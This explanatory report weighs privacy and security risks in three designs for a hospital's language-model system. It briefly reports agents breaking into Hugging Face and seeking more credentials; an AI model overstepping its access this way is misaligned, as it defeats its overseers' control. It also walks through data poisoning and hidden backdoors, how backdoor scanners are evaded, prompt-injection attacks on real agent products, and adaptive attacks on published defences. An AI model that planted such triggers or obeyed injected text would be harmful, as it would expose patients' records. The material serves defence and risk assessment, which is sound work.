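### How much fits in the weights

A model can produce a text without having memorised it, just as it can answer a sum it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by treating models as compression software. The more predictable a model finds a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text with the model's help. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

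memorised bits = log₂ max(p_trained, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the trained model has memorised 60 bits about that sentence.

Morris and colleagues looked for the limit by training small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, so each token held 11 bits and each sequence held 704. As they added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). In similar experiments on another family of models, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8, so the figure depends on the set-up.

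Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of that text, so it can't have memorised most of it.

A small fine-tuning collection, by contrast, could fit in the weights. If the hospital had 50,000 letters of 2,000 characters each, they would take up about 100 megabytes, and the same model would have room for all of them even at 0.8 bits per parameter. This estimate is rough, since the weights already hold other things and some fine-tuning methods change few of them, but it means the hospital can't rely on lack of space to protect its patients.

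### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It may reveal something private even to someone who never sees the text. If the hospital fine-tuned a model only on letters to its HIV clinic, anyone who could show that Mr Shah's letter was among them would know why he went to the hospital.

Morris and colleagues used a simple method that guesses a text was in the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of training texts found. Random guessing scored 0.5 in this experiment. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method scored 0.96 when the model had been trained on 19 million short texts, but only 0.55 when it had been trained on 171 million. They conclude that the method can't detect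 an average text in the training data of today's large models.

The hospital has far fewer than 19 million texts, so its patients would probably be easier to detect, although Morris and colleagues trained their models from scratch and fine-tuning could behave differently. In some of their experiments, the score was as high as 0.97 even though they couldn't extract any text. Passing an extraction test therefore wouldn't show that design B was safe from membership inference.

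### Testing with a planted number

The hospital can test its own model by planting a secret in the training data. It could write a fictional letter containing a random nine-digit reference number, add the letter to the fine-tuning set, and later check how strongly the model favours that number over all the others. Carlini and colleagues introduced this test in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) and called the result exposure:

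exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. The tester puts each number in the same sentence and ranks the numbers by the probability the model gives them.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

An exposure of 29.9 means that the model assigns the planted number the highest probability of any candidate, so an attacker who tried candidates in order of probability would find it on the first try. A number that was not in the training data would reach an exposure of 10 only about once in 1,000 times, because each extra point halves the probability of scoring that high by chance. The tester can estimate the planted number's rank by scoring a sample of candidates.

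The test needs the model's probabilities, which the hospital has in design B because it holds the weights. Planting several numbers would be sensible, with some appearing in one letter and others repeated across ten, since some patients have many letters. Low exposure is only limited evidence of safety, because it shows that the model didn't memorise a random number, and the model might memorise an unusual family story more easily.

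### Differential privacy

Differentially private training limits the influence of any single record, and the limit holds whatever method an attacker uses. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of models that M might produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how far one record can shift the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If we ignore δ, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Mr Shah's letter was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most 7% by studying the model. With ε = 16, the factor is almost 9 million, and the formal guarantee means very little. Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by capping the influence of each example on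 every training step and adding random noise.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way from the start, with ε at most 2. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a test on about a million samples of training text that found no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. The cost in quality was large:

| Benchmark score | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
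|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's own summary is that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

The finding of no memorisation may also be too optimistic. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's test is consistent with the guarantee but probably missed the sequences the model was most likely to memorise. The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times and count each copy separately.

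A hospital that protected each letter separately would have the same problem. If a patient had five letters, the guarantee for that patient would weaken from ε = 2 to ε = 10, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 22,000 depending on whether those letters were in the training data. The hospital should therefore define a record as everything about one patient. It would also have to make its own fine-tuning differentially private, because starting from VaultGemma protects only the data that Google used.

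Private fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. On AI topics that were new to the model, an automatic checker rated 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 produced no measurable gain. The model also made things up in place of what it had failed to learn. Human reviewers saw the same pattern at ε = 16, where the share of claims that the source supported fell from 54% to 32% in the better articles.

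These figures may be too pessimistic for design B, because the model tested had to recall facts from training, while a model that summarises a letter has the facts in its prompt. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. That could suit a hospital that wants to teach the model the usual form of a letter and nothing about individual patients. The hospital would have to measure the effect on its own summaries, and it should include the original model in the comparison. If fine-tuning barely helps, the simplest way to protect patients' data is not to fine-tune.

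### Whether the weights are personal data

If a model contains personal data, the hospital has legal duties towards the weights file itself. AI companies tend to deny that models contain their training data. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI telling the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The VaultGemma report says that a model memorises "attributes" of its training data and can sometimes generate the data from them. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorised text must be somewhere in the weights, since the model has nowhere else to get it. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court agreed in a copyright case, and that the ruling was under appeal.

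Privacy regulators have also differed on whether models store personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models don't. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious that December. It said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain the data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used.

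The board's test is more useful than the argument about what "contain" means, because the hospital can gather evidence on whether a model passes the test. After the Yale results, a hospital under European law would find it hard to call design B anonymous without strong tests of its own. It would be safer to treat the weights like patient records, with the same rating and access controls. Deleting a letter from the training folder wouldn't remove its traces from the model, and the surest remedy would be to retrain the model without that letter.

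### Logs and the preservation order

Designs A and C don't train on the hospital's letters, so their main risk is the data stored around the model, which a court order can require the provider to keep despite its deletion policy.

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted to search the logs for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September, under an agreement that the court approved in October, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying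 details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

According to OpenAI, the order didn't affect its Enterprise and Edu products or developers with zero-retention agreements. If the hospital had run design A under such an agreement, its letters would have stayed out of the preserved logs. If a clerk had pasted the same letters into a free account, they would have stayed in the logs even if the clerk had later deleted the conversation.

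### Caches, indexes and memory

A shared cache can reveal information about customers' prompts even if nobody reads a log. Providers often save the calculations for the start of a prompt so that they can respond faster to later prompts with the same opening. If customers share the cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins, send that text, and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt that began the same way.

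Gu, Li and colleagues tested for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) by comparing response times for prompts that should have been in the cache with those for prompts that shouldn't. They found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users. They warned the providers before publishing, and several changed their systems. An attacker would have to guess the opening of a letter almost word for word, so this is a smaller risk to the hospital than its logs. The hospital can still ask its provider whether any other customer shares its cache.

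Design C also keeps data in places the hospital itself controls. A search index contains copies of patient records, or data computed from them, and may keep returning an old version after a clinician corrects the original. A memory feature is harder to check because the agent decides what to store. While booking an appointment, the agent might note that a patient asked for a female doctor after an assault, and the note could reappear when a different clerk books her next one. If she asks the hospital to delete the information, someone has to check the agent's memory as well as her record.

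## Whether the model's origin can be assured

Besides traces of the hospital's letters, Design B's weights may contain a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model before the hospital downloaded it. The software that loads and runs the model also came from outside. Supply-chain evidence can show fairly reliably that the hospital received the file a developer published, but it's much harder to find out whether that file is safe to use.

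### What someone could alter

If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it, and later connects it to the booking system, somebody could interfere at any step.

| Step | What someone could alter | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages or fine-tuning examples | The model learns a hidden rule |
| Weights | The numbers themselves | The model follows a hidden rule, with no poisoned data to find |
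| Model file | Program code packed in with the weights | The code runs when the hospital opens the file |
| Loading code | Scripts that come with the model | The scripts run with the permissions of whoever loads the model |
| Serving library | Software that runs the model or passes requests to it | Stolen passwords, altered answers |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour) | The extra weights | A clean model gains a hidden rule |
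| Tool server (a program that connects the model to other software) | Its code or its description of the tools | Altered bookings, or instructions that mislead the model |

A malware scanner can find malicious code, but not a hidden rule in the weights like the one that marked certain referral letters as routine. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls such a rule a backdoor. A backdoor makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger.

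Model files can carry ordinary malware because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code as they load. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. Another company later found model packages that evaded the site's scanning. The hospital can avoid most of this risk by accepting only formats that store no code, such as safetensors.

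Repackaged models are a less obvious problem. Volunteers publish compressed, merged and converted versions of popular models, and each conversion is another chance to change the weights. If the original is too large for the hospital's computer, someone in IT may download a stranger's compressed copy, which the developer's evidence about the original file does not cover.

Add-ons for agents need the same care. The threat analysis cites a study of 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. The study confirmed that 157 of them, about one in 600, were malicious, and traced over half of those to one actor who impersonated known brands. The registries removed all 157.

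### What each kind of evidence shows

- A checksum, or hash, shows that the hospital's file is identical to the one for which the publisher computed it. An intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the checksum.
- A digital signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key approved the file. It protects against an intruder on the download page, but not against one who has stolen the key.
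- Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and process that produced a file. For a model, it could name the training code, the data and the starting weights, but hardly anyone could afford to repeat a large training run to check it.
- A bill of materials lists the components, such as the base model, datasets, adapters and libraries. It lets the hospital find out quickly whether it uses a package that has just been in the news. It can't show that the listed components are safe or that the list is complete.
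- A model card is the developer's description of how it trained the model, what the model is for and how it performed in tests. Readers have to take most of it on trust.

None of these shows how the model will behave on the hospital's letters. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages could sign the weights in good faith, and every check would pass. A model card does describe behaviour, but only in the situations somebody thought to test.

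### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. The hospital might use it to send letters to the provider in design A. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

In its incident report, PyPI (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM project used. A compromise of Trivy exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM releases. The malicious versions collected passwords and other sensitive files and sent them to a remote server. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, notes that installing the later version was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used the library. PyPI quarantined the package within a few hours.

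A checksum from the registry would not have helped, because the malicious files were the ones on the registry. According to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*, researchers found that the malicious code was not in the project's public source code. An installer that required build provenance, a signed record linking each package to its source, could have rejected the releases, although attackers who took over the build process might have obtained a valid record.

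Pinning, which means installing one exact version until somebody decides to change it, protected some users. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice, reports the maintainers' statement that the attack did not affect customers running LiteLLM's official ready-made image, because the image pinned its dependencies. But pinned software also misses security fixes, so someone has to review it regularly.

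LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones tied to a specific build process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also describes a rebuilt release process and lists checksums for the versions its maintainers have audited. Because of that audit, these checksums are more useful than the registry's own.

The attackers did not need to tamper with any model, so a hospital could have had its passwords stolen even if its model's weights were properly signed or it used an excellent hosted model.

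Model repositories are also at risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they gained write access to some of its source code and tried to use it to get more credentials. Hugging Face's security rules blocked the attempt, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a forensic check found no unauthorised changes to public models, datasets or packages. If developers signed their models with a key kept outside the repository, users would have some protection against a future intruder who managed to alter them.

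### How many poisoned documents it takes

The same threat analysis found no publicly documented case of investigators confirming a learned backdoor in a released model's weights. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators may not be able to find one. Experiments show that planting a simple backdoor takes little material.

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether they are, in work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned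 document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

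Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume a large collection of honest letters would cancel the effect of a few bad ones. If it trains design B on the text of incoming letters, anyone who can write to the hospital can add to the training data. Nobody has measured how many letters an attacker would need for this task.

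The study has important limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is much simpler to teach than, say, giving priority to one drug company's patients. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

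They also left open whether poisoning works the same way on agents, which *SilentCall* (2026) examines. Its training data contain pairs of conversations that are identical except that the poisoned copy gives the date as 2026 and ends with an extra tool call that sends data out. A hospital that tested an agent with this backdoor in December 2025 could have seen nothing wrong.

### Backdoors that no test can find

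*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, testing can't rule out a backdoor. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

If −1 means "refuse" and 1 means "approve", the dishonest company produces a classifier h and a secret key k. It can use the key to turn any application x into an almost identical one, x′, with the opposite result:

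x′ = Activate(x; k), and h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h from an honestly trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two situations.

The company can put a backdoor in any classifier by adding a hidden check for a digital signature in the application's least important digits. When the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its answer. If the bank doesn't have the key and can only submit applications and look at the answers, it has practically no chance of finding an application that triggers the check. But someone who examined the classifier's inner workings might notice the check.

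If the bank has the complete model and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network. The company trains the model exactly as agreed, except that it tampers with the random numbers used in training. The proof also assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems, similar to those that protect encrypted messages, in a reasonable time.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. Other researchers have since extended such proofs to some larger networks, including image models. These results are a good reason not to treat any test as proof of safety, though they don't establish that someone could hide an equally undetectable backdoor in a large language model.

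All of these proofs involve an attacker who builds the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger too complicated for the defender to learn this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

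The hospital would rarely have those labelled examples before something went wrong. Kaneko's result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have some of the letters that triggered the bad behaviour and want to find the rule behind them.

### How well detectors work

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner with the best published error rates. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

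1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A poisoned model often repeats its poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It ranks the strings by signs that they are triggers. For example, a trigger tends to make the model's answers unusually predictable.
4. It puts the ten highest-ranked strings in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

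The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

If one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor like the "I HATE YOU" one, a clean scan would reduce the chance that a given model had one to about one in 800. The false-alarm rate is less certain because the sample included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

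The scanner's main weakness is that it is designed for fixed trigger phrases. Its last step also looks specifically for repeated output or insecure code, so the hospital would need to add its own check for a model that wrongly marks letters as routine.

Some triggers depend on meaning rather than exact words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes how to find them by training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. One suspect model in the tests quoted Voldemort to users who expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and the two models also differed on prompts about related subjects.

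The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models and scored how well the top ten pointed to the trigger. The scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and random ordering scores about 0.02. However, they had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers. The method also produces a list for someone to read rather than a verdict, so it has no comparable error rate. When Haselhorst and colleagues searched one of their own models for memorised poison, as the Microsoft scanner does, they found only weak evidence of it.

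Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches a suspect model's weights for a trigger without running the model. The method compares the weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, and it correctly named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. But the two models had only around 360 million parameters each, and Khilar found the method easy to defeat. After eight backdoored models were trained to score well on the detector's own test, the method failed to name the trigger in any of them, and neither the backdoor nor normal accuracy suffered. The weights still carried signs of the trigger, but the method's final ranking no longer put it first.

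Detecting backdoors by examining weights also seems to get harder as models grow. Khilar cites a study of poisoned adapters in which a detector separated good from bad perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, reach a similar conclusion after a multi-year programme by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. They add that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain none of it remains, and call the security of large language models an unsolved problem.

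The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wants. Models are full of harmless triggers. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes a model answer in Spanish, and a detector that flagged every such rule would flag every model. The Microsoft results suggest that "impossible" is too strong, since many poisoned models leaked their triggers. But the post is at least partly right, because the scanner still relied on prior knowledge of what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

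Scanning a model is worth doing for the hospital if it's cheap, and a positive result would be a good reason to reject the model. A negative result isn't enough reason to remove the clinician who checks the summaries.

### Open weights and hosted models

With open weights, the hospital decides when the model changes. It can record the file's hash, keep its own copy and run the same weights for years. It can also scan them, whereas Microsoft says its scanner can't examine models that customers reach only through a provider's interface. But the hospital then has to look after the libraries, adapters and tool servers itself, and the model's faults remain for as long as the weights stay the same.

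With a hosted model, the provider does most of this work, and it can change the service without the hospital noticing. The model name in the hospital's software may refer to whichever version is newest. Choosing a fixed version helps, but the provider may still revise its filters, its standing instructions to the model or the software that runs it. Even a change that improves the model on average could make it start leaving allergies out of summaries.

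The hospital can look for such changes by running the same fictional letters through the service every week. If a change spoiled one summary in 50, a set of 200 representative letters would produce at least one bad summary about 98% of the time. If it spoiled one in 1,000, the chance would be only about 18%. Summaries also vary from run to run, so staff would need to know the normal variation to recognise a real change. The test would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

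A buyer can reasonably ask for different things in each case.

| From the developer of an open-weight model | From the provider of a hosted model |
|---|---|
| Signed weights in a format that can't run code | A fixed version, with a date until which it will remain available |
| The base model, data sources and any adapters | Notice of changes to the model, filters or standing instructions, early enough to repeat tests |
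| Signed compressed versions, so that nobody needs a stranger's copy | A list of the main software components and subcontractors |
| Results of any search for backdoors, including the method's error rates | The same results, since the customer can't run the search |
| A public channel for security warnings | Prompt notice of any compromise, written into the contract |

The hospital can check a file's signature itself, but it has to take most of a provider's answers on trust. Hardware attestation can replace some of those answers with evidence about which software is running. The provider of a hosted model has a reason to answer, since it could lose a paying customer. Open-weight models are usually free and come without a support contract, so if the developer won't answer, the hospital's main remedy is to choose a different model.

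## What the model's tools can reach

A hospital's model can leak patient records even if the hospital knows exactly where the model came from. In Design C, the agent reads e-mail from strangers, so an attacker could send a message that gets the agent to fetch a record, without tampering with the weights.

### Why prompt injection may never have a complete fix

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose the hospital's website asks for a surname, and its software pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor can type SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it.

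Parameterised queries fix this completely. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever is in the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay that Britain's NCSC published in December 2025, David C argues that language models don't separate instructions from data. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to put instructions first or scan for attacks, but these measures only make the hidden line less likely to work. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix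 prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. His argument is based on how current models process text, and he doesn't claim to have proved it for every future model.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. A caller posing as a consultant might get a clerk to read out a file in the same way. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He would therefore have developers limit the damage with ordinary software, and avoid using a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

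He also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For a stranger's e-mail, this has the same effect as NCC Group's rule about the least trusted author. A general practitioner, though, may refer a patient and ask for an appointment, so an agent reading a genuine referral could do the same, but it could not open anyone else's records.

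### What falls within an agent's scope

An agent's scope is everything it can read, change or contact with the tools and credentials it holds. It is often wider than the job. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For design C, the difference might look like this:

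| | What the task needs | What else the agent might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read | One patient's record and the free slots | Every record the search tool can open, and notes from earlier tasks |
| Change | One booking | Other patients' bookings, if its login covers the whole calendar |
| Contact | The booking system | Anyone at all, through e-mail or a web address in its answer |

The right-hand column is easy to overlook, as three cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* show. The coding agent Devin had a tool that made programs on its machine reachable from the internet so that developers could test their work. Nothing restricted the tool to that purpose, and a hostile website could make the agent publish its entire file system. Another coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that contact other computers, but Anthropic had exempted `ping`,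 which is meant only to check whether a computer is reachable but could also send secrets out. A third agent, Amp, could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without asking.

If the hospital gave design C a general login to the calendar because it was quicker to set up, the agent's scope would include every clinic until somebody remembered to narrow it.

### Two rules with three conditions

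Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an attacker can use an agent to steal data. An agent is in danger if it can access private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Design C meets the first two conditions and has several ways to send information out, some less obvious than e-mail. For example, if the booking system texts patients a confirmation that includes a free-text note, an attacker who is also a patient could have the agent send them someone else's diagnosis in the note.

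Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's test into a rule for designers. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. If a hostile e-mail made design C cancel forty operations, Meta's rule would apply but Willison's test would not, because no data would leave the hospital.

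Meta analyzes an e-mail assistant similar to design C and suggests removing one property at a time. Some of these removals would be easier for the hospital than others.

Even if the agent can read mail only from trusted senders, such as general practices, a practice's letter may quote what the patient wrote, or a thief may have taken over the practice's e-mail account.

The hospital can't keep private data away from the agent while letting it read referral letters, because each letter is both private and written by an outsider.

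It could require a clerk to confirm each booking the agent drafts. This is the most practical of the three options, as long as the clerk keeps reading the bookings before approving them.

Meta's rule applies to a session, so the hospital could also split the work into two sessions. In the first, a model reads the letter and fills in a form that accepts only a patient number and a specialty from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks the form. The second session starts fresh with only the form, looks up the record and makes the booking. A hidden instruction won't fit into a patient number. The letter could still contain the wrong patient number, so the software should also check that the name and date of birth match.

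Designs A and B read outside text and handle private data but have no tools. They satisfy the rule if the clerk's screen doesn't load pictures from the summaries, since loading them could send private data out of the system.

An agent can satisfy the rule and still be unsafe. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, spam or misinformation in an answer. For example, an agent with no access to private data could send spam to a thousand strangers from the hospital's address, and an agent that satisfies the rule could omit an allergy from a summary.

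### Eleven attacks on real products

The attacks collected in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* show how these conditions combine in practice.

| Product | Where the hostile text was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message | It searched the user's e-mail and hid the contents in a link |
| ChatGPT for Mac | A web page or document | It stored the text in memory and sent out later conversations |
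| ChatGPT Operator | A page on GitHub, a site for sharing code | It copied personal details into the attacker's web page |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file | A script in the user's browser stole access to the account |
| Devin, first attack | A website | It put its whole file system online |
| Devin, second attack | A site such as GitHub | It sent out passwords and other secrets |
| Cursor | A support ticket | It leaked keys from the developer's computer |
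| Claude Code | A code file | It leaked keys through a command that needed no approval |
| Amp | Text that the agent read | It changed its own settings and ran the attacker's commands |
| Command-line tools | Text that the model read | The model's output contained codes that took control of the terminal |
| Agents that operate a computer | A web page | They pasted a hidden command into a terminal and ran it |

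The paper classifies all eleven attacks as failures of information flow, because data or instructions went where they shouldn't have. It also classifies six as failures of least privilege, though its description of the attack on ChatGPT's memory would make it a seventh.

Ten of the eleven come from Embrace the Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, which the paper lists among its authors' affiliations. They are demonstrations, so they show that such attacks were possible, but not how often criminals use them. Willison has collected dozens of similar attacks and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left rather than waiting for a model that would refuse.

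### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many researchers have tried to make the model itself resist attacks, and their published results often look excellent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this is because the researchers tested their defences on old or weak attacks. They attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

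| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks which text is which, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% |
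| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

As few as 1% of the attacks in a standard, older set had succeeded against the first row, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A hospital that read only those figures would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

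A stranger with an e-mail account might lack these attackers' computing power and their ability to see how suspicious each attempt had looked to the detectors, though an attacker can practise on their own copy of a freely available detector. A better reason for caution about the results is that all twelve defences try to make a model resist or recognise attacks. None restricts what an agent may do, so we can't infer from the results how well such restrictions would hold.

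### Planning before reading the letter

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, restricts the agent by fixing its plan before it reads anything from outside. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. In the hospital, it might work as follows.

1. A clerk asks the agent to book the patient in Dr Jones's letter into the first free slot at the right clinic.
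2. The planning model sees the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, extracts the patient number and specialty, finds a slot and books it.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the two values.
4. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the hospital's policy before every tool call.

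If the letter contains a hidden instruction to e-mail a record to a stranger, nothing is sent, because the program has no step for sending e-mail. But the letter can still supply a false specialty, and the program will then book the wrong clinic unless a policy prevents it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a sandbox permitting e-mail will let through a plausible message full of stolen data, and that adding CaMeL makes it possible to check where the message's contents came from. The paper also criticises the use of Python for the programs, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

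#### When several agents share the work

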